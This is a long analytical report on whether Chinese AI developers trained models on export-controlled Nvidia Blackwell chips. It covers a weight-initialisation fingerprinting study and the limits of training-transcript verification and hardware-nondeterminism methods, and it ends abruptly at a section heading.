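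Converting a model for release is another ordinary process that may remove traces. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* describes how the released V4-Flash stores most of its weights, those of the routed experts, as 4-bit numbers. Four bits allow at most sixteen different values, which the software then scales for each small group of weights. The conversion therefore discards most of the fine detail in the weights, possibly including traces of the chip. DeepSeek says it does this to save memory and make the model faster, which is credible because smaller files are useful to everyone who runs the model. It also trained V4 to tolerate the loss of precision. Unemployment Labs still reported a pattern in V4's weights despite the conversion.

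To tell routine loss from concealment, an investigator has to look at what disappeared and when. If all logs expire after ninety days under a rule the company adopted years earlier, their absence is unremarkable. Missing records are more suspicious if they are only the ones that identify chips, or if the company adopted the rule just after an inquiry began. An outsider who sees only the published files usually doesn't know what the rule is or when the company adopted it.

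### How common silence is

DeepSeek's silence about its hardware does not stand out, because many developers don't disclose theirs. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of early May 2026. They found no public sign of the training hardware for more than 40 per cent of them.

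Their program searched three places for each model: its model card (the description page on Hugging Face), the linked research paper and the linked code repository. It looked for words and settings specific to a chip maker, such as "CUDA" or the name of an Amazon rental machine with Nvidia chips for Nvidia, and "CANN" or "HCCL" for Huawei. A strong sign could be enough to identify the chip maker. If the program found only weaker signs, a language model read the material and judged which chips had been used. Signs of Nvidia chips turned up for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41 per cent. Among well-known developers, only Zhipu AI disclosed the use of Huawei's Ascend chips in its training documents. Press reports had also linked DeepSeek to training on Ascend, but Ríos and colleagues found no disclosure of this in its model cards or technical reports.

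The figure for Nvidia probably overstates disclosure. Many model cards include sample code for running the model, and this code often contains the word "cuda" whatever chip the developer trained on. Since the program can stop searching once it finds a strong sign, it may have counted some of these models as trained on Nvidia chips when their developers had disclosed nothing. The program also missed some disclosures, because it didn't track some chip makers, such as Cerebras, or look beyond its three sources. Ríos and colleagues note that some information about Chinese models appears only in Chinese-language announcements. They published their code and data but gave no error rate for the program.

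The sample also limits what we can conclude from the study about large models, since the most popular downloads include many small and old ones. For closed models, Ríos and colleagues cite Epoch AI's database of notable models, which has the training hardware for only 38 per cent. More importantly for export controls, a sign such as "CUDA" identifies only the chip's maker and doesn't distinguish a lawfully bought H800 from a smuggled B200. The share of developers that disclose enough to tell them apart must therefore be smaller than the share that disclose anything.

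Some developers do name the chip. Gupta and colleagues (2024) note that Tencent disclosed on Hunyuan-Large's description page that it had trained the model on H20s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the US controls. The H800s used to train V3 had also been legal to export to China until late 2023. These two examples are consistent with developers disclosing hardware only when it is unproblematic, but they don't establish that pattern, because so many developers don't name the hardware behind models of all kinds.

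### What "technical indicators" could have meant

According to the first Reuters dispatch, the official expected DeepSeek to "remove" the "technical" indicators of its American chips. "Remove" suggests deleting or altering existing traces rather than just not disclosing the chips. "Technical" makes invoices and contracts unlikely, so the indicators are more likely to be logs, code, metadata and patterns in the weights.

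The timing makes it more likely that the phrase refers to something in the published files, because Reuters expected the model as early as the following week and outsiders can learn nothing from an internal log unless it leaks or an authority obtains it. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* interpreted the phrase this way, saying that DeepSeek would probably scrub "technical fingerprints" before release. But it was paraphrasing Reuters and had no source of its own, so its wording is not evidence that the official meant patterns in the weights. The US government may have known of such patterns in February, but nobody has shown that it did.

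If the official meant every sign of American chips, the prediction failed. *DeepSeek-V4* names Nvidia's chips and describes software that DeepSeek checked against CUDA code, and DeepSeek released part of that software publicly. The V4 documentation also does not contain the predicted claim about Huawei. If the official meant only signs of Blackwell in the weights, and Unemployment Labs is right about the pattern, DeepSeek either did not try to remove them or failed. If the official meant only Blackwell's name in metadata or in a draft of the report, DeepSeek may have removed it, but everything it published is also consistent with the name never having been there. Nor can the published material settle whether DeepSeek removed the name from its internal logs, which only its staff, and perhaps the data centre's operator, could check.

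## Traces of the chip in published model weights

Published weights are a natural place to look for a trace of the chip because developers cannot recall them. According to Claburn's *Chinese AI labs are training models on Nvidia's Blackwell despite export controls*, the engineer Will DePue left OpenAI earlier in 2026 to start Unemployment Labs. On 12 November DePue published a study of the pseudorandom numbers that fill a model's weights before training and leave traces in the finished model. The arrangement of these traces depends on how many processing units the chip had. Unemployment Labs reports that six recent models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group have the arrangement of a Blackwell chip.

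### How the chip affects the starting values

Most AI developers build their models with a software framework called PyTorch. When PyTorch initialises weights on an Nvidia chip, it takes the numbers from a pseudorandom generator called Philox. The chip divides the work among a very large number of parallel threads. Each thread has its own sequence of numbers, which depends only on the seed and the thread's position among the threads.

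DePue explains the consequence with a simplified example, which Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, retells as a team of writers filling a long row of empty boxes. Each writer has a fixed list of numbers, and they fill the boxes in turn. With 48 writers, the first writer's numbers go into boxes 1, 49 and 97. With 40 writers, the same three numbers go into boxes 1, 41 and 81. Box 97 now contains the third number from writer 17's list instead. In general, with T writers, box p contains number k from the list of writer t, where

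t = ((p − 1) mod T) + 1 and k = ⌊(p − 1) / T⌋ + 1.

Here "mod" gives the remainder of a division, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Both t and k depend on T, so a different team size moves almost all the numbers. The two teams fill only the first 40 boxes identically, because there every writer uses the first number on their list. In DePue's example, about 6 per cent of the values stay in the same place.

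On a real chip, the number of writers is the number of threads. For a large enough table of weights, PyTorch starts as many threads as the chip can hold at one time, which is 2,048 per SM on both Hopper and Blackwell. Multiplying by the number of SMs gives the thread count:

| Chips | SMs | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (SXM, the version for large servers), H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
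| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

All these chips generate the same first 270,336 values, so a table smaller than that can't be used to tell them apart. But the tables in large models are much bigger. One in DeepSeek-V3 has 7,168 values for each of 129,280 tokens, or about 927 million in all. If a Hopper chip and a Blackwell chip each filled that whole table from the same seed, only 0.03 per cent of the values would match. Developers often divide such a table among many chips, but the pieces are usually still large enough to show the difference.

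According to Tom's Hardware, the method depends on the chip's SM count, not on its memory size or bandwidth. It therefore cannot distinguish a B200 from a B300.

### Why some starting values survive training

Training adjusts most weights many thousands of times, but some initial values can survive. The best preserved belong to tokens that never occur in the training text. A language model has a table with a row of numbers for each token, and training corrects a row only when its token occurs in the text. Developers often reserve some tokens for later use, and the rows of these tokens can come out of training unchanged. Many training recipes also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which makes the numbers in an unused row smaller but preserves their pattern.

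The number of perfectly preserved values can be small. DePue used 57,344 of them from DeepSeek-V3, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. That number is 8 × 7,168, so the values are probably the rows of eight tokens. Preserved rows also help explain how a pattern could survive in V4-Flash despite the conversion to 4-bit numbers, which did not affect the token table.

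The other weights keep only a "weak but measurable relationship" to their starting values, according to DePue, whom Owen quotes. Even a very weak relationship can be detected if there are many weights. The correlation between two unrelated lists of n numbers is typically around 1/√n, so a measured correlation r lies about r√n standard deviations from zero. For a hundred million weights, 1/√n is 0.0001, so a correlation of 0.005, too small to notice by eye, would be 50 standard deviations above chance.

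Other researchers have found by a different route that the seed leaves a lasting mark. Tong, Wang and colleagues developed a method called SeedPrints, which *DistDNA* (2026) lists among the papers of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. The idea behind it is that a model with random weights already prefers some tokens to others, before it has learned anything, and that the seed determines which ones. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes how a checker can use this to decide whether a suspect model descends from a base model. The checker gives each model n inputs and averages its outputs,

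ḡ = (1/n) × (g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(xₙ)),

where g(x) is the list of numbers that the model produces for input x. The largest entries in ḡ show what the model prefers. The checker then compares the preferences of the two models with a statistical test that uses the whole distribution of values and not only its average or spread. This works even if the checker has only two trained models, for instance an early and a late checkpoint, and never sees the untrained one. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased*, the marks are detectable at any later point in training.

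Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, could tell models apart by the text they write, even when the training data was exactly the same. They found that a different random seed can be enough to create a recognisable difference. This is weaker support for DePue, because a seed often also determines the order in which a model sees its training data, so the difference need not come from the starting weights.

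Neither result concerns chips. They make it more plausible that traces of the starting values survive a full training run, but inferring the number of SMs from those traces depends on DePue's own work.

### The search and the tests

Because DePue does not know a developer's seed, he searches for the seed and thread count together. For each candidate combination, he calculates the starting values it would have produced and compares them with the published weights. He doesn't need the chip itself, because any computer can calculate Philox's output for a given number of threads.

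The search covered about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout. With so many attempts, some wrong combinations will fit fairly well by accident, and Unemployment Labs expects the best of these to reach about 8 sigma. That estimate is cautious if the scores of wrong combinations follow a bell curve, because the chance that any of the 6 trillion reaches 8 sigma is then about 0.4 per cent (about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ for each combination). The strongest result for each of the six models lies between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test that DePue reports reaches 20 sigma.

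The results are strong enough to exclude luck, although converting 1,385 sigma into a probability would be a mistake, since no real data follow a bell curve that far from the centre. The conclusion could still be wrong for a systematic reason, such as an error in the program or another kind of hardware with the same thread count. DePue guarded against one such error, overfitting, by leaving some weights out of the search and then testing the winning combination on them without adjusting it. A combination that fits the first set by accident would not be expected to fit the second.

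The most convincing test used physical chips. Kasanmascheff reports in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* that DePue recovered the same seed from DeepSeek-V3 and V4-Flash and ran unmodified PyTorch on an H100 and a B300. The H100 reproduced all 57,344 preserved values of V3. The B300 reproduced, bit for bit, 445 of the 469 rows DePue had selected from V4-Flash. According to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell*, 16 of the other 24 rows correlated strongly with the B300's output, and training had partly altered the remaining 8. Neither chip reproduced the other model's rows, and changing the seed by one eliminated the match.

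The seed was the same for both models, so it cannot explain why one matches the H100 and the other the B300. The shared seed is also good evidence that the search found the true seed, since an accidental match would be very unlikely to produce the seed DeepSeek had used for its previous model.

The evidence for the other models is less direct. DePue tested Kimi K3 on a rented GB200, which reproduced all 13 preserved rows he tried. The Vietnamese news site Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* calls this a very high correlation, so the match may not be bit for bit. For the remaining four models, DePue reports only calculated matches.

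### Which models have which pattern

All four developers have an earlier model that matches Hopper:

| Developer | Last earlier model listed with a Hopper pattern | Models with a Blackwell pattern | Matching chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (April 2026) | B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Pro (April 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026), Kimi K3.1-Pro (November 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |
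| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026) | B200 or B300 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026) | GB200 or GB300 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2 of July 2025 also has the Hopper pattern, and Moonshot disclosed H800s for both K2 and K2.5.

Kasanmascheff's article recounts that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used other GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. Kratsios published no technical evidence, but he named a specific type of chip almost four months before DePue's study, and the pattern in K3 fits that chip. The two accounts therefore support each other more strongly than if both had mentioned only Blackwell.

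The match is less close for DeepSeek. The Information had reported that DeepSeek acquired about 2,000 Blackwell chips, and the smugglers' reported preference for B200 servers fits V4-Flash. But V4-Pro matches the GB200 and GB300, which Nvidia sells mainly in large racks. If the smuggling account is right, then probably either DeepSeek had a second source of chips for V4-Pro, perhaps a foreign data centre, or the smugglers also moved larger systems, though the weights cannot show which.

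Several other Chinese developers appear not to have switched. The newest models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun in which DePue found a usable pattern all match Hopper, though these developers may have newer models in which he found none. A company whose models match Hopper may still have Blackwell chips. Tencent, for instance, may have used those it reportedly rents from Datasection for inference or for unpublished models. Zhipu has disclosed training on Huawei chips, which is compatible with a Hopper pattern if the disclosure and the pattern concern different models.

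DePue found no Nvidia pattern in LongCat-2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery and online-services company Meituan. Meituan says it trained the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large clusters of chips designed for AI. The missing pattern fits this claim but is only weak evidence for it, because a pattern can be missing for several reasons. DePue also found none in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for which there is no such explanation.

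### From initialisation to training

The pattern shows which type of chip generated the starting values, but a developer could initialise a model on one cluster and train it on another. Unemployment Labs writes in its summary that the pattern "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training", but states less carefully in its list of main findings that the six models "read as Blackwell-trained".

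Press coverage mostly followed the second wording. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, presents the study as showing that developers trained the models on restricted chips, although he adds that they may also have used non-Nvidia hardware. Financial Express goes further, claiming that most of the models were trained on a mixture of Hopper and Blackwell chips. DePue reports mixed Hopper and Blackwell patterns in only one model, Kimi K2.7-Code, which is not among the six.

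The inference is still reasonable. Initialisation is normally the first step of the training program, which fills the weights directly in the memory of the chips that will then train them. Initialising V4-Pro elsewhere would mean saving several terabytes of weights, moving them to the other cluster and loading them again, usually for no benefit. A developer might, however, move an unfinished run, for example because a rental contract ended or a new cluster became available. In that case Blackwell chips would have done some of the training but perhaps not most of it.

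The pattern matches the disclosed hardware in 24 models. This is some direct evidence both that the method identifies the chip correctly and that developers initialise their models on the same type of chip that they use for training. One example is Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which shows 152 SMs, and Nvidia's technical report names the GB200 for one phase of its training.

But 24 agreements do not show that exceptions are rare. If 12 per cent of developers initialised their models on a different type of chip from the one used for training, 24 agreements in a row would still occur about one time in twenty. Developers that disclose their hardware may also have simpler arrangements than a Chinese developer that combines owned Hopper chips with rented Blackwell ones. Blackwell chips probably did at least a substantial part of the training for most of the six models, but the evidence for this is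 much weaker than the evidence about initialisation.

Developers often continue training an existing model instead of starting a new one, and the result keeps the pattern of the original. Moonshot built Kimi K2.7-Code this way and released it six weeks before K3. It presumably added the small part with the B200 or B300 pattern later and had to initialise it then. If so, Moonshot had access to B200s or B300s as well as to the GB200s or GB300s that fit K3's pattern. The older weights in K2.7-Code don't show whether their later training ran on Hopper or Blackwell, because their pattern would be the same either way.

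The method can therefore miss Blackwell use in a model built on older weights, and it cannot date DeepSeek's change of hardware precisely. R1 and other models that DeepSeek released between V3 and V4 build on V3, so they would keep its Hopper pattern even if DeepSeek had trained them further on newer chips.

Inheritance can also make the evidence look more extensive than it is. K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as K3, and DePue thinks it may be K3 with additional training. If so, the six models come from five original runs.

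### The AMD alternative

AMD's MI300X AI chip can also produce these thread counts. It has 304 compute units, which are roughly equivalent to Nvidia's SMs. DePue tested a physical MI300X with only 148 or 152 of these units active and obtained the same arrangements as on Blackwell.

To tell Nvidia's chips from AMD's, Kasanmascheff used small differences in how they carry out one calculation. Philox works with whole numbers, so its output is the same on every chip. PyTorch then converts this output into the small positive and negative fractions that a model starts with, and their last digit can depend on the chip and its software. For V4-Flash, Nvidia's and AMD's chips would have produced different results for 377 of the preserved values. The published weights match Nvidia's result in 363 of these cases and AMD's in none. The other 14 match neither, perhaps because training changed them slightly.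 If AMD chips had initialised the model, nearly all 377 should have matched AMD's result, so the test rules out AMD chips for V4-Flash's initialisation.

The test was inconclusive for the other five models, probably because it needs values that have survived exactly. A statistical resemblance is far too coarse to reveal a difference in the last digit. DePue still considers AMD very unlikely for these models, because a developer would have had to configure an entire cluster in the same unusual way.

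DePue's argument is stronger for MiniMax-M3 than for the other four models. M3 matches 148 units, and there is no obvious reason to leave exactly that many active on an MI300X. The other four match 152, which is half of the MI300X's 304. AMD's software can divide a chip into equal partitions that behave like separate chips, so a whole cluster of MI300Xs split in two would be less strange than DePue suggests.

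Even so, AMD remains an improbable explanation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Ant Group would all have had to move from Hopper to AMD chips within months of one another and divide them in the same way. DeepSeek also released V4-Pro together with V4-Flash, which it certainly initialised on Nvidia hardware, and Kratsios's allegation about Moonshot concerns Nvidia's GB300. Even if the chips were AMD's, they would probably have been restricted, since the United States also controls exports of the MI300X to China.

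### How many chips the training runs needed

Unemployment Labs also estimates the size of the five runs with the 6 × N × D rule. It assumes that each run used the type of chip that initialised the model, at 35 per cent of the chip's peak speed, for two to three months (six to eight weeks for V4-Flash).

| Training run, largest first | Lowest and highest plausible number of Blackwell chips | Best estimate |
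|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1,000 to 8,000 | 2,000 to 3,000 |
| V4-Pro | 750 to 6,000 | 2,000 to 2,500 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 400 to 6,500 | 1,100 to 1,650 |
| V4-Flash | 250 to 4,500 | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 200 to 2,000 | 500 to 600 |

Other sources give different figures. The iXBT article gives 4,500 chips for K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and about 12,000 for all five runs. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips to train its most advanced AI* gives the same total, with a plausible range of 7,000 to 22,000. The best estimates in the table add up to 6,600 to 9,250. Financial Express reports costs of $200 million to $300 million for some of the clusters, while the version of the study with the lower chip counts puts the largest cluster at $150 million to $200 million. Unemployment Labs revised its report on 12 November, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models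 to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, so the two sets of figures probably come from different versions.

The lower set is probably the current one. Kasanmascheff's article, which seems to have appeared slightly after the first reports with the higher figures, gives the same estimate and range for V4-Flash as the table. DeepSeek's own data for V4-Pro also fit the lower set better. A B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, and 35 per cent of that is about 7.9 × 10¹⁴. At that speed, V4-Pro's training, at about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, would take roughly 143,000 chip-days, or about 2,300 chips for two months or 1,600 for three. Three thousand chips would have finished in less than seven weeks, faster than the study assumes.

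Neither set of estimates is precise. The Vanguard notes that DePue is not confident in the numbers, because they depend on assumptions that cannot be checked against the weights. A run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips, and the highest estimate for V4-Pro is eight times the lowest. The estimate for DeepSeek-V3 came close to the number of chips that DeepSeek disclosed, which shows that the formula can work when the length of the run and the hardware are known, but for V4 both are assumed.

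The costs are even less certain. DePue derives his price of about $70,000 per chip from a Wall Street Journal report that some 36,000 Blackwell chips for ByteDance's use in Malaysia would cost more than $2.5 billion. That price covers buying and installing the hardware, and a developer that rented chips for three months would have paid much less. DePue also suggests that the developers have probably spent billions of dollars in total on export-controlled chips. The weights cannot support that claim, because they contain no information about the chips that a developer used for other work.

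### The reach of the method and outside checks

The method works only for models with published weights. The developer must also have initialised the weights on a GPU, using software that divides the work as PyTorch does, and enough of the starting values must have survived. A developer that knows about the trace can avoid leaving it, so the method may be more useful for models that already existed in November 2026 than for later ones.

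Outside confirmation is still limited. According to Soha, DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently checked his results, but he has not named them, so others cannot ask them what they checked. Both companies also compete with the four Chinese developers.

Kasanmascheff writes that DePue offers the scripts, the selected rows and the test outputs to reviewers on request, whereas Soha describes the code as public. Soha also cites a 14 November analysis by an outlet called New Runtime, which found data from five sets of weights in the public repository but none from V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro, so the five sets can have included at most four of the six models. At that time, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

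The main test should be easy to repeat. A reviewer would need the public weights of V4-Flash, the seed and layout that DePue found, ordinary PyTorch and a few hours on a rented B300 and H100. If the B300 did not reproduce the rows, or the H100 did, the central finding would fail. Nobody can test the unnamed official's account of DeepSeek's chips in this way, which is a good reason to give DePue's result more weight than that account, even before anyone has repeated the test.

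The developers' own logs could probably show whether Blackwell chips were also used for training, but The Vanguard found no comment from any of the four companies.

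## Checking a declared training run by recomputing parts of it

A developer that has to show its records to a checker, such as a regulator or an auditor, can hand over enough material for the checker to repeat parts of the training. This material, which researchers call a training transcript, contains the training data in the order the model saw it, the code and its settings, the random seeds, and the checkpoints. Recomputing parts of a run could in principle show which chips did the training and not just the initialisation, which can't be determined from published weights. But researchers developed the method mainly to find out which data a developer had used, and it needs changes before it can help identify chips.

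### What the checker receives and recomputes

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a protocol that starts before training. The developer computes a hash of its dataset, a short string that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes. It combines this hash with a random number it chooses to get a seed, which determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. This prevents the developer from choosing convenient starting weights or rearranging the data afterwards to make a false run produce the right final weights, because any change to the data also changes the starting weights and the order.

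After training, the checker confirms that the last checkpoint is the model in question and that the first one follows from the seed. It then runs a few cheap tests on every segment, meaning the stretch of training between two checkpoints. One test looks for segments in which the weights moved unusually far. Another looks for sudden jumps in the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts, on data held back from training. A third relies on what the model remembers. For a piece of data d and a checkpoint W,

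memorisation = (average loss of W on held-back data) − (loss of W on d).

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, this value was highest, on average, just after the model trained on d, and then gradually fell. If memorisation of the data declared for a segment does not peak at the end of that segment, the transcript is suspect. The test needs only about 1 per cent of the data.

The checker then retrains every suspicious segment, plus some chosen at random. The random ones matter because a developer could have cheated in the same way throughout, in which case no segment would stand out. Retraining seldom gives exactly the reported weights, so the checker accepts a segment if

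‖R − W‖ ÷ ½(‖R − V‖ + ‖W − V‖) < ε.

Here V is the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W the reported checkpoint at its end, and R the result of retraining. The formula expresses the gap between W and R as a share of the distance the weights moved. The tolerance ε must be large enough for honest developers to pass but small enough to catch dishonest ones. The checker can set it by retraining the same segment several times and seeing how much the results vary.

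Choi and colleagues say that checking a training run can take as little as 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original run, but this covers only the tests that need little computation. Their main experiment used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the run into 18 segments, so retraining one segment would add another 5.6 per cent.

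### False transcripts that the checks catch or miss

The protocol caught several kinds of false transcript:

| False transcript | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Two different runs joined together and presented as one | The weights jump at the join, and the model does not remember the data from before it |
| The same, with invented checkpoints to smooth out the jump | The invented checkpoints do not remember the data declared for them |
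| Undeclared data added to a segment | The weights move too far, and retraining ends in a different place |
| Declared data that the developer never used | The model does not remember these data |

The memorisation test did not detect added data, because the checker cannot test for data it does not know about. Retraining did detect added data, even when it made up only 5 per cent of one segment and came from a different kind of text. The protocol can still miss modest additions to a few segments and small direct changes to the weights. A developer might also hide a large change by using a lower learning rate (the size of each correction) than it reported. The defence based on a fixed data order does not work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training material. This is a serious gap for a model like DeepSeek's V4, which generates text in the later stages of its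 training.

Later research has concentrated on forged data. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) distinguishes forgers who choose false data or methods and train forwards from those who invent the checkpoints first and then look for data to fit them. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) examines attacks that keep the true checkpoints but replace one batch of data with another that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. A developer could use one to deny having trained on copyrighted text, for example. The simplest version draws many random batches from the permitted data and keeps the one whose effect on the weights is closest to that of the original batch.

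Earlier researchers had argued that the remaining error would look like ordinary hardware noise. Suliman and colleagues measured both and found that the forger's error was often several orders of magnitude larger. A checker who knows the normal level of noise can therefore set ε close to it and catch the existing attacks. Better attacks may be possible, since in theory infinitely many batches can have exactly the same effect on the weights, but Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding one made of valid data may be computationally infeasible.

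A developer that wants to hide its chips needs none of these tricks, because it can hand over the real data, code and checkpoints and change only the line that names the hardware. The data will pass the tests because they are genuine. If the developer trained a segment on a B200 and the checker retrains it on an H100, the weights will probably differ slightly, but the tolerance is meant to allow for such differences. Choi and colleagues list hardware details only as an optional part of the transcript that can make retraining easier. Their protocol would therefore probably miss a false statement about the chip, unless the checker also looked closely at the small differences that the protocol is designed to ignore.

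### Why chips give slightly different results

A chip keeps a fixed number of binary digits for each value and rounds or cuts off the rest. As a result, the order in which it adds values can change the sum. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 16-bit numbers. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 first, and then 1, gives 1. But if the chip first adds −65,504 and 1, the result is −65,503, which the 16-bit format cannot represent. The chip rounds it to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

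Different chips add numbers in different orders for several reasons. Nvidia's chips multiply numbers and add up the products in specialized circuits called tensor cores. Badash and colleagues found that, with 16-bit inputs, the tensor cores of Ampere, the generation before Hopper, add eight products and then the next eight, while Hopper's add all sixteen at once and keep one more binary digit. The number of processing units (SMs) also affects the order, because software divides large tables of numbers differently among 132 SMs than among 148. Differences in memory speed can also change the order in which parts of a calculation finish.

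Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, measured how far these small differences grow during training. They trained two models on each of three Nvidia chips from different generations, the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, on 50,000 pictures, and fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights on 1.1 million tokens of Shakespeare. They kept the software version, seed and data order the same on all three chips and switched on the settings that make calculations repeatable.

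Repeating a run on the same type of chip gave an identical model, but using a different type changed the weights, and the gap widened as training went on. Overall quality hardly changed. The image classifiers were right in 89.9 to 90.7 per cent of cases, though they could assign quite different probabilities to the same picture. The type of chip thus has a lasting effect on the weights, but an inspector can recognise it only by repeating the run and comparing the results, because a single set of weights does not show what another chip would have produced.

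The numerical differences are mostly systematic. When a finished model processes the same input on the same type of chip with the same settings, the results nearly always agree to the last bit. Some changes in the settings, such as a different way of storing the weights in fewer bits or a different attention algorithm, leave a distinct pattern that a checker can recognise even on a different type of chip. A change that affects only the order of addition, such as splitting each layer among more chips, is detectable only on the same type of chip, because the differences between chip types would otherwise mask it. Other changes, such as distributing successive layers over more chips, leave no numerical trace. A checker who wants to identify the chip therefore also has to know, or guess, many of the software settings.

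### Testing whether the declared chip is the real one

If a developer declared that it used H100s but trained on B200s, a checker could start from one of the developer's checkpoints, repeat the next few training steps on an H100 and on a B200, and compare both results with the weights the developer recorded after those steps. If the B200 reproduced these weights exactly and the H100 did not, the declaration would almost certainly be false. Without a match on the B200, a mismatch on the H100 would prove much less, because a wrong software version or an undeclared change in the data could also cause it.

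Whether the test can tell Hopper chips from Blackwell chips depends heavily on the number format. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) compared the tensor cores of eleven Nvidia chips, using specially chosen inputs and then up to ten million random ones. With 16-bit and 19-bit inputs, the Hopper H100 and H200 behaved identically to the Blackwell B200. With 8-bit inputs, Hopper keeps 13 binary digits after the point while it adds, and the B200 keeps 25. When adding 1, 2⁻¹⁴ and −1, Hopper therefore drops the middle number and gets 0, while the B200 gets the correct answer, 2⁻¹⁴.

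A run that used 8-bit multiplication could therefore contain many small differences between the two generations. In a 16-bit run, the tensor cores produce no such differences. The results may still differ because the software divided the work for 148 SMs instead of 132, but this is weaker evidence, since someone could program the other chip to divide the work the same way.

The checker may not need to own the chips. Badash and colleagues wrote a program that simulates the tensor cores of Nvidia's Ampere, Ada Lovelace and Hopper chips on an ordinary processor. Its results matched those of the real chips bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices. The user has to tell the program which chip to imitate, so a checker who distrusts the developer's declaration could try each candidate. The program does not cover Blackwell, but Khattak and Mikaitis have published a model of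 one Blackwell chip, the B200. Neither reproduces a complete training step, which also includes other operations and the exchange of data between chips. Simulation is also slow, so it suits a few selected multiplications better than a whole segment.

Exact comparison also demands a lot of the developer. Many programs try several ways of doing a calculation when they start and keep the fastest, and Suliman and colleagues point out that this can change the order of addition between two runs on the same machine. The developer must have fixed and recorded these choices to give the checker a run that repeats exactly. The checker also needs to know how the developer divided the model among perhaps 2,000 chips, because this affects the order in which the cluster adds up their contributions. Checking only a few steps at a time helps, but most developers save checkpoints much further apart. Choi and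 colleagues suggest that the developer could retrain a chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints more often. If it did this on H100s for a segment originally run on B200s, the new run would probably not end at exactly the recorded weights.

I know of no published test that checks, on a full training run, whether the developer used the Hopper or Blackwell chip it declared. The method looks feasible if the developer cooperates and trained in 8-bit numbers with fixed settings, but much less promising if the developer prepared for the test. It could train on Blackwell in 16-bit numbers and add them in the same order as Hopper does, though this would slow training somewhat. It could also evade the test with 8-bit inputs. Khattak and Mikaitis found that an older type of instruction makes both the H100 and the B200 convert 8-bit numbers to 16 bits first, after which the two chips give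 identical results.

Methods that make training easier to check can also destroy evidence of which chip the developer used. If every type of chip produces the same weights, the weights can't be used to identify the chip. Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights from every pair of their three chips. They trained in 64-bit numbers and rounded to 32 bits after each layer, which removed most of the small differences between chips. When a value lay close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the original trainer recorded which way it was rounded, and the checker copied that decision.

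The record of rounding decisions may still contain traces of the chip used. In the experiments, a checker with a different chip had to correct about 20 to 25 values per training step, whereas one with the same type of chip should need no corrections. Coarser rounding made corrections unnecessary, so it removes this trace too. The protocol of Choi and colleagues can also remove a trace from the first checkpoint, as a side effect. It takes the starting weights from a public generator that gives everyone the same numbers, so the initialisation pattern that Unemployment Labs used would disappear if all developers adopted the protocol.

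The rounding method is impractical for the largest models. For GPT-2, the compressed record was 18 megabytes per step of 512 tokens, or about 35 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the 33 trillion tokens of V4-Pro would need more than a million terabytes, and the true figure would be higher because V4-Pro has many more layer outputs to record. AI chips are also much slower with 64-bit numbers than with the short formats that developers normally use.

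A model's answers also contain small numerical errors, but these arise on the chip that produces the answers, so they don't show which chip trained the model. Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, could identify the type of chip running a model from its inputs and outputs, with an accuracy between 83.9 and 100 per cent when they had access to the model's internals. This helps a customer who pays for an H100 and suspects that the model is running on a cheaper chip. If DeepSeek trained a model on B200s and served it on Huawei chips, however, the method would identify the Huawei chips.

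### How many segments to check

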